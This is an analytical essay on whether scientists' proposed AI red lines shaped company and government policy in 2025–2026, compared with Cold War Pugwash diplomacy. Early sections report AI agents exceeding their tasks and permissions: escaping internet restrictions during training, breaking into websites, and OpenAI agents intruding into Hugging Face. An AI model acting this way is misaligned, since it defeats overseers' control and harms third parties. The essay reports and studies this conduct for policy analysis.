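In the April 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model like that could very probably carry out the attacks that the scientists described. If OpenAI's rating is right, Astra has the ability that the scientists said no system should have. OpenAI built Astra and released it with restrictions.

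A defender of the release could argue that it should be judged by the harm people can do with the model, and that trusted experts need the model's skills to repair weak systems before rivals build something similar. That policy is reasonable, but it differs from the scientists'. It also depends on the restrictions holding and on the model not acting on its own while the company is testing it.

Events over the summer had already cast doubt on the second condition. Since July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported tests in which models did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. The cyber red line mentions "serious financial losses", so these intrusions may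 not have strictly crossed it, but they showed that companies can't always keep their most capable systems confined to a test environment.

### Why companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic then held back some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

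These pauses are the best evidence that a limit can bind companies in practice, but incidents seem to have prompted them, rather than the scientists' list. The first pause came 29 months after the Beijing meeting and weeks after the July incident. OpenAI's own rules also contributed. In early August, the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Neither company mentioned the red lines in its published reasons for pausing.

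The scientists may still have had indirect influence. Employees who share their worries can press for caution from inside, as some did in the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Managers might also have reacted less strongly to the incidents if nobody had warned them about such behaviour. But safety researchers inside the companies had been studying the same dangers for years, so the warning could easily have come from them. The evidence of the scientists' influence would be stronger if a company stopped because a test showed it was nearing one of the five lines, before anything had gone wrong.

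### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI was starting to help build its own successors, and agents in the July incident had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents of that kind could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

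Those are the subjects of the scientists' first and fourth lines. Amodei's remedy is different, though. He wanted more time for safety work, where the scientists had listed things that should never happen. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether the company does what it claims.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
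3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, including China, but keep their controls on exports of advanced chips.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed to slow and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called Amodei "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). The chip controls would make it hard to persuade Beijing to accept the plan, since Chinese officials complained about such controls at the Geneva talks in 2024.

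On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the firms to police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. No Chinese company signed. These measures could help reveal that a model had crossed a red line, but they don't define that line.

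Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a slower pace at the frontier, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. The speed limits are close to the scientists' first red line, and they would apply to the frontier company Amodei heads. He still thought stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

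Anthropic also paused the general release of its own new advanced models, moved early training of its next model from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly and said that no incident had caused the training delay. The decision deserves more weight than another signature would because the company had first sold shares to the public only days earlier.

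The limits are still modest. A two-week wait slows self-improvement but doesn't prevent it, and Anthropic will decide for itself whether the delay has done enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front so that competitors copy its safety practices, but thezvi argues that this also encourages them to build more powerful AI, and that even the best of those practices are inadequate.

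### Which lines the law enforces

No law in force in the United States or the European Union forbids the five capabilities as the scientists define them. Older criminal laws punish people who make biological weapons or break into computers, but they were written for human offenders and don't specify which abilities a company's model may have. Newer laws mostly require companies to manage the risks.

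California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. These risks include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and can amend them. Anthropic handles these duties in a document separate from its better-known scaling policy, so breaking that policy doesn't automatically break the law.

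The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the whole list. Developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A company can still build a dangerous model if it shows that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

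New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. In China, the compulsory tests before release have concentrated on forbidden content.

### Rules for governments, not orders to companies

Supporters of the dialogues can fairly object that the scientists never expected companies to obey the red lines. The signers addressed most of their enforcement plan to governments. They asked states to register models and training runs above certain sizes, adopt compatible rules and deny world market access to any country whose rules fell short. Developers would have to show that their systems stayed within the red lines, but regulators would set the requirements. On this view, it is unfair to judge the red lines by whether OpenAI or Zhipu followed them within thirty months.

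There is some precedent for such a slow route from voluntary text to law. Singer reports that recommendations and a voluntary pledge from China's AI industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But a Chinese ministry guides that alliance, and the scientists' list has no such direct route into law.

The objection answers the complaint that companies ignored the list, but it doesn't excuse the delay. The signers wanted registration "immediately" and working tests before any system came close to a line. Governments have not agreed on the common standards the signers asked for. Judging by OpenAI's own rating, AI systems reached the red line for cyberattacks before those standards existed.

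## Western scientists and their governments after 2025

The scientists wanted governments to enforce their red lines, and most of the companies they hoped to restrain were American, so US policy mattered more to them than any company's promise. In the eight months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration undid or rejected several policies that resembled their demands.

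### Five American decisions

Yaqi Li, an international-relations graduate who has worked at research institutes in Singapore and Shanghai, names the five decisions in the essay for China Focus. The table lists each decision next to the closest demand from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), with a rating of how far the two conflict.

| Date | US decision | Nearest IDAIS demand | Conflict |
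|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI | Register advanced models (Ditchley, Beijing) | Strong |
| 11 February 2025 | The United States did not sign the Paris summit declaration | Keep holding summits and support global governance (Venice) | Weak |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute | Give safety institutes enough resources (Venice) | Partial |
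| 23 July 2025 | The White House published its AI Action Plan | Keep cooperation on safety apart from rivalry (Venice) | Strong |
| 24 September 2025 | Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the UN | Set up international institutions that can enforce red lines (Beijing) | Complete |

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. That position is incompatible with what the scientists had requested in Venice, which, according to IDAIS, was an international body that might eventually tie market access to compliance. Li calls the debate a reversal of roles because China endorsed multilateral oversight, but both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

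Biden's order had required developers to report their largest models, the closest thing the United States had to a register. IDAIS (2023) had asked for more, including the registration of open-source copies. Trump revoked the order and three days later signed a replacement titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

The Paris summit is weaker evidence. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports that the declaration called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. That fell far short of registration or red lines, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Vice President JD Vance objected by dismissing "hand-wringing about safety", as *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports, whereas someone who shared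 the scientists' fears might have thought the text too weak to sign.

The renamed institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gained the task of protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and kept testing models. Geopolitechs mentions the center's reported evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, which put it about eight months behind the best American models. The scientists had asked for well-funded testers, whatever they were called, so part of what they wanted survived. In December 2025 the international network of such institutes, which the United States had launched with nine other members, also dropped "safety" from its name.

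In the Action Plan, the administration told agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Kraus notes that the plan addresses some risks. But it makes international governance part of the contest with China, and the scientists in Venice had asked states to keep safety out of that contest.

The gap between the scientists and Washington already existed under Biden. His White House relied on voluntary commitments from the leading companies, sought exemptions for private firms from the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and tightened the chip controls that Beijing resents. Predictions of American policy based on the scientists' consensus would have been too optimistic in 2024 and badly wrong in 2025.

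The word "safety" may have made things worse. Kraus reports that some Republicans believe it stands for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" linked to censorship. None of the five Beijing red lines concerns speech, but scientists who asked for "AI safety" were using a term their listeners already associated with another dispute.

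California and New York, by contrast, have laws on how developers disclose their safety practices, and legislators in seven other states have introduced similar bills, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* California also makes large developers report serious incidents to a state office, which resembles the Ditchley request that governments track such incidents. After attempts in Congress to override state AI laws failed, Trump issued an executive order against those laws. In it, he also asked Kratsios and the White House adviser David Sacks to propose a national standard to replace them, ArcaMax reports.

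### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other Western governments also talked less about danger in 2025, though they moved less far and partly for reasons of their own.

**Britain** didn't sign in Paris either and gave little explanation. It then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was a small loss for the IDAIS scientists, because cyberattacks and biological weapons, the subjects of their London statement, count as security. Britain kept backing Bengio's international report and opened its first AI dialogue with China. But it has not given the scientists binding rules. Ministers kept postponing legislation, and the government's AI update of September 2026 still lists no bill on frontier models.

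Hinton and Bengio both work in **Canada**. The country hosted the 2025 G7 summit in Alberta, where the statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier, the G7 had agreed a code of conduct that covered testing for self-replicating models, which is close to the first of the Beijing red lines. Both texts needed the agreement of seven governments, so they are a poor guide to what Canada itself wants, particularly because one of the seven is the United States. Canada has its own safety institute, which signed a cooperation agreement with the British one.

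**The European Union's** AI Act is the law that comes closest to the scientists' list. But the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in early 2025, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act. France had already joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, only 18 months after proposing to add them.

Kraus connects France's change of position with Mistral, a French AI start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. France changed its position a year before Trump's election, so the election can't explain the change. The European scientists had lost influence to a domestic company, and a friendlier US president would not have restored it.

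### Who gets a hearing

A government can reject scientists' advice and still ask for it, so access needs separate evidence.

The International AI Safety Report is the most official channel any Western scientist has into governments. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States, which had backed the first, declined, as Bengio confirmed. American scientists, including Stuart Russell, still worked on it as individuals.

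Access to Congress has also become less formal. Bengio and Russell testified at a Senate hearing in 2023. During that Congress, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held three closed briefings for all senators and nine forums on AI, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

In September 2026 Hinton spoke at a private Senate briefing convened by Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democratic minority. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other two speakers as Max Tegmark, who has signed two IDAIS statements, and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

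Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more" to set up safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Sanders had invited both parties, but SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which relays NBC News, reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Because this was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody testified under oath and there is no official record, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out.

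Like a cross-border dialogue, a private session on extreme danger attracts people who already take the danger seriously. The legislators Hinton most needed to persuade stayed away.

Hinton had met more powerful people in China. In July 2025, apparently on his first visit, he and Andrew Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. The official accounts don't record which risks they discussed, and China's government had ceremonial reasons to receive a Nobel laureate while hosting its main AI conference. Even so, reports of his Washington briefing mention no executive-branch official of that rank.

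Sanders also heard from two Chinese participants, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. They joined online for a livestreamed panel he chaired at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 with Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue said that rivalry between the two countries was real but that they needed "safe zones" for cooperation on AI safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Xue had signed a very similar statement in Venice.

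The reaction showed that such an invitation can draw political criticism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Fox News stressed that Xue chaired a committee backed by China's science ministry. Critics in Washington thus objected mainly to the post that brings Xue close to power in Beijing. On the same day, two Republican senators wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

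Within days of objecting, Bessent was expected to lead the American side in official talks with China on AI risk, so he can't have opposed all such discussions. He may have objected to a political opponent holding them, or to the choice of guests.

Less is publicly known about meetings with the executive branch. Some Track II participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less than its predecessors did. The participant who writes for Geopolitechs agrees, describing the administration as cold towards safety talks for about a year and interested mainly in chips. By contrast, executives of frontier companies sat at the leaders' table at the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, Brookings reports.

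### The separate-worlds argument

Li attributes the scientists' weak position in Washington to a divide between the people who attend Track II dialogues and those who brief congressional committees. They work in "largely separate professional worlds" because their funders and aims differ. Private foundations, including Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy, pay for the dialogues. Congressional hearings are shaped by other think tanks, which depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry and whose priority is to keep America ahead. Li cites the glossary of AI terms by Brookings and Tsinghua as an example. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has produced, but no mechanism carries its definitions to the federal agency that sets technical standards.

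The same essay describes the IDAIS researchers as "the same individuals who advise their respective governments on AI policy". Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, but both could be true if participants advise some governments and not others. The participants' careers fit that reading. Xue has advised Chinese ministries and Bengio has a British mandate, but no American on the first four IDAIS lists is listed with a past or present federal government post. The lists often leave out earlier jobs, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

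In Britain, there is more overlap between the people in these dialogues and the people in government. The Ditchley signers included Sana Khareghani, a former head of the UK government's Office for AI. Li also cites Jade Leung, who went from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British institute.

Li gives no count of witnesses or careers to support the claim about Washington. A September 2025 House hearing partly fits it. The three Republican witnesses came from the R Street Institute, the University of Texas and the Stimson Center, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), and none had signed an IDAIS statement. But the witnesses argued for deregulation, not military advantage, saying that state laws would stifle innovation. The scientists seem to face at least two rival groups of advisers, and Li describes only the security-minded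 one.

Helen Toner, whom Li lists among the former associates of the Oxford centre, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 as interim head of a Georgetown University research centre, according to CSET (2026). She spoke about how Chinese firms copy American models. An expert from the safety network can evidently get a formal hearing, at least on competition with China.

The argument fits the security dialogues less well. Colin Kahl and Sarah Beran came from the circles that Li says are closed to participants. Their difficulty is that they served the previous administration. If that is the obstacle, a change of president could remove it faster than any reform of think tank fundraising.

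### What changed in 2026

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that senior officials in the US and China grew more worried after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April 2026. On 24 April a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May. In June a Democrat and a Republican in the House were promoting a joint framework for frontier AI, according to *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

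After the Hugging Face incident, the Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded details from OpenAI and called its conduct "reckless", IAPP reports. By September, Cruz was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, according to Semafor. A bill about weapons lets Cruz address these risks without taking up the disputes over speech that had bothered him, so he may not have changed his mind about "safety" since 2025.

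None of this had become law. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin 2026) noted on 4 September that the Senate was in recess while news of further incidents came out. Ten days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu 2026) reported that the parties still hadn't agreed. Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill to stop AI agents from escaping human control, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it out of concern for innovation.

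The White House adopted some of the scientists' vocabulary. In late September it agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and signed a voluntary accord on the same subject with six companies. The London signers had wanted delays where necessary, but Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

Officials who favour talks may also want something different from them than scientists do. Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control attaché in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that dialogue lets Washington see where Chinese AI is going and find its vulnerabilities. Li makes a milder version of this argument, urging Americans to regard Track II as "intelligence, not concession". The argument might persuade sceptical senators, but it would also give Chinese scientists who heard it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

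### Scientists or shocks

Two writers close to the dialogues disagree about what makes governments act. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, argued afterwards in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology could counter the ambitions of companies and states. The Geopolitechs writer thinks governments act when an event frightens them, as they did after Chernobyl, when they agreed on international rules for reporting nuclear accidents. The writer expected Mythos to have a similar effect.

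The dates favour the second view. The scientists issued four statements between October 2023 and July 2025, and American policy moved away from them in roughly the last six months of that period. It began to move back after Mythos, and moved faster after Hugging Face. The Treasury announcement came five days before Sanders's panel, so the panel can't have caused it.

The gap between Western scientists and their governments narrowed partly because the scientists' priorities changed. In London, in the month Mythos was released, they put cyberattacks ahead of loss of control, which brought them closer to what officials already feared.

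The best evidence of the scientists' influence is a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to SBS, it would require developers of powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down and would let the government order a shutdown. The scientists had asked for much the same at Ditchley, including the termination of every copy. But Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in response to Hugging Face, and an off switch is obvious enough that they could have thought of it without a joint statement.

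The two explanations can also be combined. An incident makes legislators want to know what happened and whether it will get worse, so they turn to people who have been predicting it. Hinton's briefing included both a scientist who had issued the warning and an investigator of the event, and Hinton called Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl". On this account, the scientists' statements persuaded few people in 2024 but made them the obvious people to consult in 2026. Companies also contributed. They were commenting on the draft Senate bill before its text was public, and OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, according to Gold and Wu.

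Cruz's bill may help to separate these explanations. Mythos and Hugging Face were shocks that drew attention to cyber risk, but no AI-assisted biological attack on a similar scale is publicly known. If Congress legislates on biological risk anyway, a similar shock can't be the whole reason. Warnings will have mattered too, though they have come from biosecurity specialists and the companies' own safety teams as well as the IDAIS scientists.

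## Cold War scientists and changes in state positions

American and Soviet scientists also met unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons, a technology they feared, and historians have had decades to study whether governments listened. Those scientists were like-minded too, at least about the danger of nuclear war, so their record can show whether a like-minded group can still change a state's position.

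### How a circle of experts changes policy

Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of the journal issue that made the term well known, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
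- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help;
- standards for judging whether a claim in the field is sound;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices aimed at the problem.

By this definition, an epistemic community must have like-minded members, so claim A, that participants already shared the central worry, describes a normal feature of such groups. The IDAIS signers clearly share values, causal beliefs and policy aims. They fit the definition's third item, shared standards for judging claims, less well, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a future AI system would escape human control.

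The group can then change policy in five steps:

1. The experts develop a shared account of cause and effect, for example that a defensive weapon makes war more likely.
2. Some of them gain access to officials, or officials come looking for them.
3. The officials are uncertain. They can't foresee the consequences of their choices, or their success depends on what other states do, and their usual rules of thumb don't help.
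4. They accept the experts' account, rethink what their country's interests are and adopt a policy. They may then influence other governments.
5. The idea persists because members of the group take posts in ministries and international bodies, or because institutions they helped create keep guiding policy.

Haas didn't think expertise could override power. A study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in the same issue, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the "political whirl". AI is now one of the main subjects of US–China rivalry, which is a bad sign for any group of experts working on it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research focused narrowly on scientists and single cases. That makes success look more common than it is, since scholars have less reason to study experts who had no influence.

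### Changing Soviet minds about missile defence

In the early 1960s some American scientists concluded that anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, would make nuclear war more likely. For example, suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 80% of them. Without defences, the victim can still fire back the remaining 200, which is enough to deter the attacker. If each side has a defence that stops 150 warheads, a country that fires first gets 850 through, while one that waits gets only 50 through, so in a crisis both governments have a reason to go first. To get 200 through after an attack, a country would need 350 surviving warheads and therefore 1,750 in total, 75% more than before.

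The Pugwash Conferences gave the Americans a place to make this argument to Soviet colleagues. About thirty scientists attended the first one in 1957, in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. Rani writes in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* that Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other opportunity to discuss security policy. The paper re-examines the case, relying mainly on the work of the Cornell political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

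At least two important Soviet participants were sceptical at first. The best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet delegation, who strongly doubted the American argument in January 1964 but was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who had met him before and after he changed his mind thought those meetings were the reason. The argument was also foreign to Soviet military planners, who still intended to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

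The dialogue persuaded at least one influential doubter, although the testimony comes from the American side. He already shared the Americans' aim of arms control, but he changed his mind about whether missile defence helped. A modern parallel would be a Chinese scientist who fears loss of control over AI but at first regards joint testing as a cover for espionage, and who changes their mind after several meetings. A list of signatures can't show such a change because it records only people's final positions.

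Soviet policy took much longer to change. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defence, but he refused. That year a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about such limits at a Pugwash conference, and their argument caught the attention of political leaders in Moscow. In December Soviet officials attended a meeting of a bilateral study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

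The two governments signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It allowed each country only two defended sites, which they reduced to one in 1974. An observer in 1964 who took the delegation head's new opinion as Moscow's position would have been wrong for at least three years, but right by 1972. This supports claim C, that agreement among scientists can make governments seem closer to agreement than they are, but it also shows that governments sometimes adopt the scientists' view later.

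It is much less certain that the scientists caused the change. They had ways to reach Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but Rani found very little evidence that they appealed to him or his colleagues directly. Soviet leaders did use the American argument in public and in private, so somebody had explained it to them. American officials could have done that, and the Soviet leaders may have repeated the argument only to show they were ready to negotiate.

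Rani considers two explanations about equally likely:

- Soviet advisers had given up on missile defence, so their leaders could win a popular agreement by trading away something useless.
- The leaders still had hopes for the technology, in which case the scientists' warnings were crucial.

That gives the scientists roughly even odds of having made the difference. One commenter thought this fitted poorly with the study's conclusion that Track II diplomacy "can have very large effects". Another suspected that Rani had picked the case because it succeeded. Rani replied that the aim was to learn how much a dialogue can achieve at its best, not what a typical one achieves.

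The idea came from American experts, not from Pugwash, and some of them were close to power. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow among the members of a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. All three later served as national security adviser, and Kissinger held that post when the treaty was signed. Haas's journal issue includes Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, which Haas counts among the cases where experts framed the issue before negotiators took it up.

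### Velikhov, Gorbachev and the seismic stations

In nuclear testing, a Soviet scientist had direct access to the country's leader from the start. Yevgeny Velikhov was a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became Soviet leader three months later, and Velikhov became a close adviser, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026). All three took part in the events they describe.

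Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration wasn't interested. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge, deep cavern, which would supposedly make its seismic signal 300 times weaker. Soviet officials distrusted American demands for frequent inspections on their territory.

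Better seismometers offered a way round both problems. On 14 September 1979 a Norwegian array had recorded a distant earthquake and, about a minute later, a small Soviet nuclear test. The earthquake dominated the record at the low frequencies normally used to study earthquakes, but the half-kiloton test stood out as a sharp peak at slightly higher frequencies. Stations close to a test site could therefore detect small explosions without anyone inspecting the site.

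In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy build seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov consulted colleagues, sought government approval over a weekend and signed. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations. Soviet seismologists had to wait two years for an invitation to Nevada.

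The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors but now had foreign instruments around its main test site, a real change in its position. Gorbachev had stopped testing before the project began, so the scientists didn't persuade him to want a ban, but they gave him a way to show that other countries could check one. Nobody involved had been a doubter either. The success came from access and a useful technique, and a critic relying only on claim A would not have predicted it.

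The effect in Washington was slower. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same, but supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium into law in October 1992. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, which removed much of the case for testing, so the moratorium can't be attributed to the stations alone.

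### Pugwash's weak standing in Washington

The conferences had less influence on the American government than on the Soviet one. According to a Physics Today review of *Unarmed Forces*, officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs" with unrealistic hopes for peace. Soviet scientists could overcome this through personal connections to the leadership, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

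Lack of money also weakened Pugwash. Eaton openly criticised American foreign policy, while the scientists who led Pugwash preferred quiet statements on narrower technical and political questions. After they broke with him, Pugwash "was run on a shoestring", according to its co-founder Joseph Rotblat, quoted in the reference entry *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The entry also cites a literature review that found the organisation almost constantly in danger of insolvency. The break freed Pugwash from a controversial patron but left it with less money for the regular contact on which its influence depended.

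Johnson's administration was cautious about missile defence and sought limits on it through official channels such as the Glassboro summit. After Kosygin refused, McNamara announced in September 1967 that the United States would build a limited missile defence. By then, American scientists had spent more than three years telling Soviet colleagues that such systems were dangerous, and had persuaded the head of the Soviet delegation, but they were unable to prevent their own government's decision.

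The failure was only partial, because five years later the United States signed a treaty that reflected their argument. Individual American experts also had good access, as the Harvard–MIT seminar shows, but they owed it more to their universities and government connections than to Pugwash. The Pugwash guest list alone is a poor guide to American influence because it omits the people who mattered most.

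### Few openings or many

Evangelista attributes this contrast to the structure of the two states. A centralised state offers outsiders few openings, but leaders can quickly adopt an idea once it reaches them. An open state has many openings, in Congress, the press, the universities and the agencies, but none is enough by itself, so supporters have to build a coalition. Velikhov got an answer from his government over a weekend, while the American supporters of a test moratorium needed six years.

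Events after 1989 also test the theory. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) reports that as Soviet politics opened up, supporters of disarmament could campaign more freely but became less effective at getting their policies carried out. The theory predicts this result. However, the Soviet economy and then the Soviet state were collapsing at the same time, and either collapse would have made any policy harder to carry out.

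The slower American route may have lasted better. The 1992 law also required the government to start negotiating a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and negotiators completed one in 1996. It still isn't in force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so. Even so, von Hippel and colleagues report that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998.

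If the theory holds for AI, a few well-placed people in Beijing could matter more than hundreds of signatures. Evangelista is careful about extending it to China. He asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet ones had, and whether Chinese leaders could act on their advice if the security establishment objected. Several Chinese IDAIS participants have ties to the science and foreign ministries, but so far none has a documented relationship with Xi Jinping like Velikhov's with Gorbachev. The closest thing to one is Xi's letter praising Andrew Yao's scientific work.

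The theory implies that in the United States a joint statement can at most start a coalition. The statement's supporters would then need legislators from both parties, allies in the agencies and probably some of the companies.

### Scientists as judges of their own influence

Much of the evidence that scientists changed policy comes from the scientists themselves. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, drafted a report for the Academy of Sciences on its first fifteen years. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The report was an internal assessment rather than publicity, but Millionshchikov had an obvious interest in showing the Academy that the trips were worthwhile.

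Supporters of the AI dialogues have repeated these claims. After the Venice meeting, Gardels credited Pugwash with a similar list of treaties and presented IDAIS as its successor. The comparison is well supported for the two series' aims, but much less so for their effects.

Testimony from politicians is better evidence, though it also has problems. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, summarises a literature review in which people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 and 1972 treaties directly credited Pugwash. The review also reports that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. It names Velikhov as one of these scientists. Gorbachev had no need to flatter Rotblat, but he was praising Pugwash to its co-founder.

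Archives haven't settled whether Cold War scientists changed state positions. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the Pugwash conferences and the organisation's complex structure among the obstacles to research. Evangelista worked in Soviet archives but found less than he had hoped, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

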